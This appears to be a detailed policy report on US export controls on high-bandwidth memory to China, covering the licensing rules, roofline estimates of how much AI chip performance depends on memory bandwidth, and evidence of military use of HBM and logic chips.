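| Memory | Data wires × speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, first generation | 1,024 × 1 | 128 | 40 | 3.2 |
| HBM2 | 1,024 × 2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
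| HBM3 | 1,024 × 6.4 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 × 9.6 | 1,229 | 110 | 11.2 |
| GDDR7 | 32 × 32 | 128 | 168 | 0.76 |
| DDR5 | 16 × 6.4 | 12.8 | 126 | 0.10 |

The areas are the least certain part of the calculation. *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, pointed out that the exact stack areas behind BIS's figures were not known. This makes no practical difference for the newer generations. An HBM3 stack would have to cover about 410 mm², almost four times its actual size, to come down to the threshold density of 2. HBM2 is closer to the threshold and would reach it at 128 mm². If a stack sits inside a larger package, the exporter must use the package's area, so a larger package would lower the density without changing the memory.

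The threshold separates HBM from every other common kind of DRAM. GDDR7 would need to be more than two and a half times as fast in the same package to reach it, and DDR5 about twenty times as fast. BIS intended this separation because it wanted to avoid controlling consumer memory, and it noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

Within HBM, the threshold does not separate advanced stacks from old ones. A first-generation stack from 2015 has about a tenth of the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, yet both need a licence. The first-generation stack has a higher bandwidth density than HBM2 because it is so small. The entry therefore covers a way of building memory, regardless of generation.

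The threshold also does not limit the total bandwidth a buyer can assemble from ordinary memory. Sixteen GDDR7 chips supply about 2,050 GB/s, more than two HBM3 stacks do. But they take up twelve times the area of the two stacks, and space near the edges of a processor is limited. Bandwidth density is therefore a reasonable measure of what makes HBM unusual. How much worse an AI chip performs without HBM depends on how the chip uses its memory.

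### Who needs a licence

A seller needs a licence to send a controlled stack to Macau or any country in group D:5, which includes China. Advanced processors need a licence for more destinations, including countries in groups D:1 and D:4 unless those countries also belong to certain groups of allies and partners. A seller can send a loose stack to a country in D:4 but not D:5 without a licence, unless a restriction on the buyer or the use applies.

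One such restriction also applies to Chinese companies abroad. A seller needs a licence to ship a stack to any destination if it knows the stack is for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a subsidiary of one. A Chinese chip designer's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore faces much the same restriction as its parent in Shenzhen. Stacks made in South Korea are covered if they meet the terms of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted exports of HBM software and technical know-how to the same destinations. Companies had to comply from 31 December 2024.

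The chance of getting a licence depends almost entirely on who owns the buyer. BIS presumes approval when an American or South Korean company applies to send HBM to its own plant in China, and denial when the buyer is Chinese-owned. The policy makes no separate allowance for civilian use, so a Chinese hospital's supplier faces the same presumption as a defence contractor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has since moved exports of certain commercially available chips to case-by-case review, which is less strict than a presumption of denial.

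### The licence exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies to export older HBM for less powerful chips without a licence if the sale meets certain conditions. The stack must have a density below 3.3, and the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of close partner countries, with no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. A stack below 3.3 still needs a licence if the sale fails any of the other conditions, although The Next Platform took that figure to be the general limit for exports to China.

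The limit lets through ordinary HBM2 and excludes later generations. A faster version of HBM2, whose wires each carry 2.4 gigabits per second, has a bandwidth of 307 GB/s. If it covers 92 mm², its density is about 3.34 GB/s per mm², just over the limit. A stack little more than one square millimetre larger would pass, so uncertainty about the area could affect whether a real sale falls within the limit.

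Suppose a Chinese company designs a networking chip that uses HBM2 and has computing power below BIS's thresholds for processors. The company must buy the memory directly from an eligible exporter, not a distributor. The exporter must send the stacks directly to the plant that will package them with the designer's logic die. That plant cannot be in a D:5 country or Macau if it also produces advanced-node chips.

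A packaging plant owned by a company from the United States or certain partner countries can send the finished chips to the designer and confirm this in writing to the producer. A plant with any other owner, such as a Chinese packaging firm, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks inside them and compares the number with what it sent before passing the chips on. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter has to stop and find out why. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

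These conditions show that BIS was worried about loose stacks of older HBM reaching makers of more powerful chips. It would let a Chinese company have the memory inside a modest chip if someone outside China could account for the stacks.

### The temporary licence

The December 2024 rule also included a temporary general licence, which lets companies use existing supply chains without applying for a licence for each shipment. It runs until 31 December 2026 for HBM, to give companies time to adjust. It mainly serves companies whose goods pass through a restricted country during manufacture but end up elsewhere.

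Under the temporary licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows HBM to end up in any country once it is part of another product, unless that product is itself one of the advanced computing items the licence covers. BIS explained that some consumer electronics contain HBM and would not otherwise raise concerns about advanced AI. There would be no reason for this allowance if HBM were dangerous in every use.

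### Finished chips

Paragraph c does not cover a co-packaged chip that combines HBM with logic if its dominant function is processing. An Nvidia data-centre GPU, for example, is not covered, even though the package may contain six or eight HBM stacks. BIS reasoned that the rules for the finished product were enough, and that its concern was HBM sold on its own.

Paragraphs a and b of ECCN 3A090 classify chips by how fast they do arithmetic. They use a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under paragraph a. Less powerful chips can also be covered if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.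 Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so designers can stay outside all three paragraphs by combining modest arithmetic performance with a great deal of HBM.

The exclusion also makes the HBM entry unusual. A loose stack needs a licence because it might be joined to a powerful processor, but once it is joined to a processor, BIS assesses only the processor.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS restricted HBM on both of the statute's grounds, the military-contribution test and the foreign-policy ground, which refers to human rights. The HBM entry lists "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" as the reasons for control, while the chipmaking machines in ECCN 3B001 are also controlled for "national security". Exporters use these labels to find the right part of the regulations, but the labels are weak evidence of how strong the case for control is.

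BIS's first argument was that advanced memory has "military, intelligence, and surveillance applications". The applications it described are uses of AI models, which could condense large amounts of information into points a commander can act on and help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the surveillance of minorities and dissidents. The battlefield uses and the cyberattacks fit the military-contribution test if the contribution is large enough. Surveillance fits the foreign-policy ground better, because a government can repress its own citizens without becoming a stronger military opponent.

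The Bureau of Industry and Security mostly asserted these uses without citing evidence. In explaining the HBM entry, it named no weapon, military unit or intelligence programme that uses HBM, and mostly described what AI "can" or "may" do. In the January 2025 rule, it did cite the US intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment, which found that China was rapidly improving its AI and its analysis of large datasets. That finding is evidence of China's ambitions in AI, but it does not directly concern memory. Officials may well have had classified evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

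BIS next argued that advanced AI chips need HBM. It stated that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain HBM, and that a fast processor cannot reach its full capability if its memory is too slow. This need is not a legal ground in its own right, but it connects HBM to the military uses of AI, and without it HBM's contribution could not be "significant".

BIS cited no source for this claim either, but the first half is easy to confirm. AI Frontiers reports that every major maker of AI chips uses HBM, including Huawei, the Chinese company that designs some of the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips. It also argues that chips with older HBM are inferior "no matter how fast their processors are". Universal use is good evidence that designers prefer HBM at current prices, but it does not show how much performance they would lose with less of it, and BIS gave no measurement of that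 loss.

The remaining reason concerned China's own chip industry. BIS wrote that China's advanced computing chips "rely upon imported HBM" and that the new entry would slow the country's attempts to make its own AI chips. It linked this indirectly to the military-contribution test, arguing that China's leaders want a world-class military by 2049 and regard a semiconductor industry free of foreign suppliers as critical to that goal. BIS attributed part of this argument to Chinese state media, which had called integrated circuits the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion, but it did not cite a particular report.

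This reason fits the statute least well. Congress did not make slowing a foreign industry a ground for control, so the argument works only if the chips China would otherwise make add significantly to its military potential. If they don't, the argument comes close to trade protection, and BIS did mention harm to the "technology leadership" of the United States and its allies in the same discussion.

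The claim that Chinese AI chips depend on foreign HBM is also BIS's most specific and the easiest to test. If true, it is evidence both that HBM is necessary and that China cannot readily get it at home. BIS's explanation of the entry doesn't include import volumes, the number of Chinese chips that contain foreign HBM, or an estimate of how soon Chinese suppliers might replace it, any of which could have supported the claim.

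## How much of an AI chip's performance comes from its memory?

How much performance a processor loses with slower memory depends heavily on the task. BIS did not estimate this loss. If Nvidia replaced the HBM on its H100 processor with the memory from one of its graphics cards, the chip would generate text at roughly a quarter of its present top speed but would still process a long prompt about as fast as before.

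### The roofline model

Engineers estimate such losses with the roofline model, which compares how fast a processor can calculate with how fast its memory can supply the numbers. Peak compute, *P*, is the largest number of operations the processor can perform each second, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. Memory bandwidth, *B*, is measured in bytes per second. Arithmetic intensity, *I*, is a property of the task: the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. The attainable speed is the smaller of two limits:

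attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

The two limits are equal when *I* = *P* ÷ *B*, a ratio that *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls the machine balance. In its example, a CPU that performs 1 trillion operations per second and has 50 GB/s of bandwidth has a balance of 20 operations per byte. A task with an intensity of 5 would run on that CPU at a quarter of peak speed. Doubling the CPU's bandwidth would double the task's speed, but doubling its compute would not help. For a task with an intensity of 40, the reverse is true.

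Language models do both kinds of work. When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all its tokens (words or pieces of words) together, which is called prefill. The processor fetches each weight, a number the model learned in training, and uses it for every token in the prompt, so intensity is high and compute limits the speed. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the processor must fetch the weights again for each one, and bandwidth limits the speed. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

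Training mostly resembles prefill, because the model processes all the tokens of a text at once (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). But developers now also train models on model-written text and through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that chips that are good at running models have therefore become important for developing them too.

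### One model on three processors

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, so the weights take up 70 GB. To write one token for a single user, the processor reads all 70 GB and performs about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The intensity is 2 operations per byte.

Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth. At 2 operations per byte, the memory can support only 3,350 billion × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of the chip's peak compute. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chip can generate at most 48 tokens per second.

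The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It performs 296 trillion operations per second, about a seventh of the H100's compute, but has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. The third processor in the table is hypothetical and combines the H100's logic die with the graphics memory of Nvidia's L20 card, which Tom's Hardware lists at 864 GB/s.

The last column shows a compute-limited task, reading a 10,000-token prompt. This takes 1,400 trillion operations, not counting some extra work that grows with the prompt's length. The processor needs to read the weights only once, so the intensity is about 20,000 operations per byte.

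| Processor | Compute (trillion 8-bit operations/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Writing for one user (tokens/s, at most) | Reading a 10,000-token prompt (seconds, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3,350 | 48 | 0.7 |
| H20 | 296 | 4,000 | 57 | 4.7 |
| H100 with graphics memory | 1,979 | 864 | 12 | 0.7 |

The L20 uses GDDR6, an older type of memory. Sixteen GDDR7 chips would supply about 2,050 GB/s and raise the third processor's limit to 29 tokens per second. Giving up HBM would then reduce the writing speed by about 40%, compared with 74% with GDDR6. The model also would not fit on one L20 card, which has 48 GB of memory.

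All these figures are theoretical limits, and fast chips fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model generating text for one user reached only 27% of the H100's peak bandwidth, compared with 81% on the L4, a cheaper Nvidia card with graphics memory. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated text only about four times as fast. Part of the reason is that a CPU has to launch each small step of the calculation, which causes a delay that faster memory does not shorten. When Chen removed much of this delay, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. The delay should matter somewhat less for a 70-billion-parameter model, which has more data to read at each step, but the fourfold gap in the table probably still overstates the difference a single user would notice.

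Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 helps isolate the effect of memory because the chips have the same compute. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports "materially better" output per chip from the H200 than the H100 when memory is the bottleneck, at a similar hourly rental price.

### Batches, long contexts and mixtures of experts

A chip in a data centre usually serves many users at once. It reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of everyone in the batch, so a batch of *b* users raises the intensity from 2 to 2*b* operations per byte. Compute becomes the limit at about 295 users on the H100, which has a machine balance of 591, but at only 37 users on the H20, which has a balance of 74. Beyond that point the H20 can generate no more than about 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users,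 which makes the H20 the weaker chip for short exchanges with many people.

Long contexts favour the H20 over the H100. A model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache, which the processor must read in full to generate that user's next token. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. At the longer length, both chips would spend more time reading caches than calculating, so the H20 would keep its lead however large the batch. At 4,000 tokens, the H100 would overtake it only in batches of roughly 200 users or more.

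The caches also take up memory. With 70 GB of weights loaded, an H100 has room for 7 of the 4,000-token caches, an H20 for 19 and an H200 for 52. Operators make room for more by spreading a model over several chips.

A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer. This greatly reduces the computation for each token, but all the experts have to stay in memory because any of them may be needed next. Batching also becomes less effective. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, each expert handles one thirty-second of the batch, so an operator needs 32 times as many users to get the same use out of each weight the chip reads. Such models have even started to make prefill memory-limited, according to *FengHuang*.

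### Compute has outgrown memory

According to AI Frontiers, William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1994 to describe the problem that processor speeds were growing much faster than memory speeds. The same has happened with AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit compute doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, those rates would multiply compute by about 127 and bandwidth by less than 8.

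Some of the growth in compute came from specialised hardware. Nvidia's early chips had no 16-bit units. The company added them from 2016, and later added circuits designed for the matrix multiplications in AI. Ma and Patterson found a smaller gap between compute and bandwidth growth for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use in simulations. From 2012 to 2022, 64-bit compute rose 80-fold and bandwidth rose 17-fold.

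HBM kept the gap from growing even larger. Nvidia's first data-centre chip with HBM, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of its best predecessor with graphics memory. Since then, bandwidth has grown about 27% a year on chips with HBM, roughly 14 percentage points faster than on chips with graphics memory, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

The table lists several leading American chips, with figures mainly from Patel and Singh. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its 8-bit figure is twice its listed 16-bit speed.

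| Chip | Compute (trillion 8-bit operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 591 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 412 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 192 | 8.0 | 563 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.37 | 626 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 144 | 4.9 | 514 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 74 |

Between the H100 and the B200, bandwidth kept pace with 8-bit compute because Nvidia bought more and better HBM. It has continued to do so with its Rubin generation, which has eight stacks of HBM4 that would supply about 16 TB/s at 2,048 GB/s each. The first five chips in the table all have balances between about 400 and 630, even though three different companies designed them. A designer who could not get this much bandwidth would have little reason to pay for so much compute, at least for generating text.

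Huawei's Ascend 910C has a similar balance of processing power and bandwidth at a lower level of performance. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025), the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth than the 910C, which implies roughly 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 3.2 TB/s for the Huawei chip. Huawei has since introduced the Ascend 950DT and plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. That puts the 950DT at 4 TB/s, about the same as the H20 and half as much as the B200. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 960DT will have twice the H200's bandwidth well before the end of 2027, the earliest IFP had expected a competitive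 Huawei chip. These specifications do not show how many chips Huawei can make, which depends partly on its supply of HBM.

### Why the United States began to count bandwidth

Nvidia could not sell the H100 to China, so it designed the H20 to stay just under the compute limits in ECCN 3A090, which did not limit a processor's memory bandwidth. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 in one part of ECCN 3A090.b. Dividing 2,368 by the die's area of 814 mm² gives a performance density of 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2 in the other part.

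The H20 was slower or faster than the H100 depending on the task. Tom's Hardware called it up to 6.7 times slower in AI work, which is the ratio of the chips' 8-bit compute. SemiAnalysis called it over 20% faster at running language models, which is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths. The second estimate became more important as models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering, because almost all of that writing is decode.

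In April 2025, IFP urged the US government to stop a Chinese order for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. It cited an existing rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China. IFP calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the chips across some 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700, which made little commercial sense. It also proposed that BIS either use memory bandwidth as a control parameter or restrict data-centre chips containing HBM that BIS already controlled when sold separately.

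The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence for export to China and the other D:5 countries, and to companies headquartered there. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence, according to Fortune (2025).

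For the first time, a processor could need a licence because of its memory, regardless of its arithmetic performance. This indirectly supports BIS's claim that memory matters. The government told Nvidia it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but it did not explain how much bandwidth contributes to one. It also set the requirement in a message to the company and did not publish a general threshold. However, BIS did include memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule on H200-class processors.

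The requirement immediately affected sales, and NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. By late July the government was signalling that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to a later Fortune report. It granted some licences in August, but they brought in only about $60 million, according to NVIDIA's annual report. Those low sales are poor evidence of the chip's value, because Chinese regulators also banned H20 imports that year to promote domestic chips.

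### Doing without the newest HBM

If engineers can get the same results with less HBM, a country that cannot buy it loses little. Engineers outside China also have good reason to use less, because of its price. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper until the 2026 shortage.

The cheapest method is compression. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the processor has to read and doubles the roofline limit on how fast it can generate text. Patel and Singh report that good methods can compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. In practice the gain depends on the software. Chen cut weights from 16 bits to 4 on the L4, which should have made the chip almost four times as fast. It ran 3.6 times as fast with one program but only 1.05 times as fast with another. Designers can also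 shrink the key-value cache, and a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek reduces it about tenfold.

But compression also works on chips with HBM, so they keep their relative advantage. With 4-bit weights, the H100 with graphics memory could write 25 tokens per second, while a normal H100 could write 96. To match a normal H100 running the 8-bit model, the version with graphics memory would have to compress each weight to about 2 bits, which is below the range in which Patel and Singh report minimal loss.

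Operators can also use HBM only where it is needed. Many already run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and the prefill group could use graphics memory or LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. In the worked example, reading the prompt takes 0.7 seconds with either kind of memory. The operator pays for a fast network between the groups, since a 10,000-token prompt for Llama 3 70B produces a cache of about 3.3 GB that has to be sent from one to the other. This is the most serious objection to the claim that AI needs HBM, because a large part of the work could be done without HBM and without slowing it much.

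Cheap memory is much less suitable for decode. By Ma and Patterson's approximate figures, an HBM4 stack supplies 1,638 GB/s and uses 40 watts. Matching that bandwidth would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which would use about 96 watts but hold more than ten times as much data. That tradeoff can make sense for very large models with few users. Qualcomm has prioritized capacity in its AI200, which has 768 GB of LPDDR per card. Flash memory stacked like HBM might eventually hold weights, but it is slow to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it could not hold a cache that changes with every token.

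Some designers avoid HBM by keeping the whole model in SRAM on the logic dies. The first chip from the American company Groq has 80 TB/s of on-chip bandwidth, ten times the B200's, but only 230 MB of memory. Patel and Singh estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 576 of these chips in nine racks. Each user then gets about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as from an H100. Cerebras, also American, makes each chip from an entire wafer and fits 44 GB on it, still too little for the 70 GB model. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external DRAM because models had outgrown their chips. Customers will still pay for the speed. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras. But these designs need much more logic silicon, so they would do little to help a country short of advanced logic dies as well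 as HBM.

The remaining option is to use more chips with older HBM. A processor with eight ordinary HBM2 stacks would have about 2 TB/s of bandwidth, so matching one B200's bandwidth would take four processors with 32 stacks in total, compared with the B200's eight. This helps a buyer who can get plenty of old HBM, but not one who is short of every kind. It also uses more electricity. Four of Nvidia's A100s have about the same total bandwidth as a B200 but draw up to 1,600 watts, compared with its 1,000. The chips also have to exchange data for every token, and each exchange adds delay.

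IFP estimates that H200s deliver nearly as much performance per dollar as the newer Blackwell chips on many tasks that involve running models. Training on H200s would cost about 50% more, and the tasks that suit Blackwell best could cost up to five times as much. A government that considered the work important enough could pay the extra if it could get the chips.

The Next Platform reports that two Chinese supercomputers from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, also appear to use ordinary DDR4 memory instead of HBM, along with 14-nanometre chips. Both are in the exascale class, meaning they can perform about a billion billion operations per second. They are evidence that a determined state can run very large simulations without HBM, but they provide little evidence about language models, whose decode phase needs unusually high memory bandwidth.

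More direct evidence comes from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). MiniMax moves the key-value cache to solid-state drives to get around the limits of the chip's HBM. The result shows that a well-designed model can make up for a large difference in hardware. But the comparison is between different models, and Nvidia's customers could use the same techniques on chips with about twice the bandwidth. The 950DT still relies on HBM, at about 4 TB/s, to reach that speed.

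## What is known about military use of high-bandwidth memory and of logic chips?

Chinese military buyers have named Nvidia processors in hundreds of public purchasing records, but the researchers who studied those records quote none in which a buyer requests high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the processors contain HBM, so a military can depend on it without ordering it separately.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether the chips are built into weapons or sensors, run in military computing centres, or used to train commercial AI models that armed forces later adopt. In weapons and sensors, the use of logic chips is clearly better documented than the use of high-bandwidth memory. This is not true of the other two settings, where nearly all the evidence concerns packages that contain both.

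### Weapons and sensors

All the direct military uses of HBM that companies and the US Navy describe involve radio signals. In electronic warfare, forces detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radar and radio. A receiver measures the incoming waves many millions of times a second, and a processor has to find the important signal and respond almost at once. The processor is often a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a logic chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after manufacture. Some FPGAs have HBM in the same package.

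The American company Mercury Systems sells circuit boards built around such FPGAs. Its product page *Model 5585 and Model 5586 3U OpenVPX FPGA Boards* advertises two of them for phased-array radar, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Mercury claimed that these boards have 20 times the memory bandwidth of DDR4, according to Microwave Journal's *3U VPX FPGA Modules First to Market with High Bandwidth Memory*. For a later board, it claimed up to eight times the bandwidth of a system with external memory and 63% lower power, according to EEDesignIt's *Mercury Rolls Flagship Model 5560 FPGA Co-processing Board Powered by AMD Xilinx*. The power saving could matter as much as the speed in a small aircraft. Intel also lists radar and electronic warfare among the markets for an FPGA with built-in DRAM, along with broadcasting and medical imaging.

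All of this is marketing. Mercury's product page names no aircraft, ship or missile that carries the boards.

The specifications also leave some doubt about how much the HBM adds. The Model 5585 has eight converters, each of which takes up to 250 million 16-bit samples a second. Together they produce 4 GB/s (8 × 250 million × 2 bytes), and a single channel of DDR4 can record roughly 20 GB/s. HBM becomes useful if the FPGA has to read the same samples many times, for example to search many frequencies at once, or if it also takes in data from other boards, which could add 25 GB/s over the two 100-gigabit network links.

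The best-documented case is a US Navy development contract. Inknowvation's *ONR Forensic Memory System (FMS) Phase II*, an entry in a database of government research awards, describes a signal buffer by Expedition Technology, a small company in Virginia. The receiver writes every sample into the buffer with a time stamp, and new samples overwrite the oldest. When a detector finds a signal of interest, the buffer outputs the raw samples from before, during and after that moment, so analysts can examine data they would otherwise have lost. An 8 GB buffer receiving data at 4 GB/s would hold the last two seconds.

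Expedition Technology specified HBM for its very high data rates. It intended the system for signals intelligence and electronic warfare, including jammers that record a radar pulse and send back an altered copy. But in the project's first phase, in 2022, the company mentioned only "bulk memory", so HBM looks like a design choice rather than a Navy requirement. The second contract was due to end in October 2026, and a development contract is not evidence that any unit uses the result.

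Military use of logic chips is better established than that of HBM, since a guided missile or a modern radar cannot work without a processor. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes sensors on missiles as historically "processor limited". Limits on bandwidth, delay and power restrict how many objects a missile can track, which can shorten the range at which it finds a target. The Pentagon's project addresses these limits with a chip that computes inside its own memory, not with HBM.

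The Pentagon is also backing an electronic warfare processor from Lockheed Martin and Intel. The Department of Defense's *Electromagnetic Warfare* (2025) calls the processor "dual-use". Its designers attribute part of its expected speed to high-performance memory, which is evidence that memory in general is important, but not that HBM in particular is.

Defence suppliers also work with other kinds of memory. Mercury Systems stacks ordinary types of DRAM for military electronics and markets them in *Stacked high-speed DDR4 and DDR5 memory useful in harsh battle environments*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has sought non-volatile memory, which keeps data without power, for environments with radiation and extreme temperatures. If direct use in weapons were the only test, the case for controlling these products would be at least as good as the case for controlling HBM.

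### Nuclear-weapons simulation

The clearest evidence that HBM serves a weapons programme is its use in two of the main supercomputers at US nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so these laboratories rely on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Crossroads, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, runs on Intel processors with 64 GB of HBM in each package. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 AMD processors, each with 128 GB of HBM that supplies 5,300 GB/s.

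A simulation of this kind divides the weapon into a very large number of small cells. At each time step, the processor reads the pressure, temperature and velocity in a cell and its neighbours, does a short calculation and writes the results back, so it moves a lot of data for each operation. If a program performs one operation for every two bytes moved, then by the roofline model, El Capitan's memory would limit each processor to 5.3 trillion bytes per second × 0.5 operations per byte = 2.65 trillion operations per second. That is about 4% of the processor's peak of 61 trillion for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

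The Crossroads processors give a rough idea of what HBM adds, because the same chip can also use ordinary DDR5. HBM supplies about 1,600 GB/s, while DDR5 would supply about 300 GB/s. A program limited entirely by memory bandwidth could therefore run about five times as fast with HBM. This is a calculated upper limit, and real programs gain less because they also spend time on calculation and on exchanging data between processors.

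Weapons simulation is also older than HBM. Livermore's Sequoia, which started running in 2012, used ordinary DRAM. American designers developed most of the warheads in today's stockpile on far weaker computers and checked their work with live tests. HBM lets a laboratory run more detailed simulations or finish them sooner. That could significantly help a country that no longer conducts live tests, although building a bomb does not require HBM.

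China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and has similar reasons to simulate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule on advanced chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, cited the use of exascale supercomputers in developing weapons. But the two Chinese exascale machines from 2021 appear to use DDR4 rather than HBM, and much less is known about later ones. The research firm Hyperion believes China installed another each year from 2022 to 2024, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. The publication saw only "an outside chance" that any of these used HBM. It thought the machines planned for 2025 and 2026 almost certainly would, but this was a guess made before anyone outside China could check.

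The military link is clearer for the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which builds the Tianhe supercomputers. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to NUDT because it believed that earlier Tianhe machines were supporting nuclear-weapons work. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), in which the corporate-intelligence company WireScreen announced its study of procurement by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reports that NUDT has since awarded a contract worth roughly $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers, or about $116,000 each. That price suggests the computers contain accelerators, and therefore probably HBM, although networking and storage may account for some of the cost.

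### Chips in Chinese procurement records

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing documents to attract commercial suppliers, and several groups have searched them for AI chips. The first large study was *Silicon Twist*, released in 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank. *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and identified 24 contracts for 97 individual AI chips, a category that included both graphics processors and FPGAs.

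The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. The numbers are small partly because the public record is incomplete. The PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in the same period, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. The researchers also could not confirm that the chips in the public contracts had reached their buyers.

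Later searches found much more. WireScreen analysed over 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular accelerator. The table gives WireScreen's counts for four Nvidia chips and the memory each contains.

| Chip | Records naming it | Memory in the package |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | HBM2 or HBM2E |
| A800 | 70 | HBM2 or HBM2E |
| H100 | 58 | HBM2E or HBM3 |
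| H800 | 17 | HBM2E or HBM3 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China under earlier export rules. The four counts add up to 322, so well over half the records may name a chip with HBM, though some could name more than one model and be counted more than once.

The buyers included the PLA's Rocket Force, Air Force and Cyberspace Force. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit asked for A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. This is good evidence of a military use for logic chips but weaker evidence of one for HBM, because most password cracking involves a lot of calculation on very little data. HBM adds little unless the passwords are protected by a method designed to require a lot of memory.

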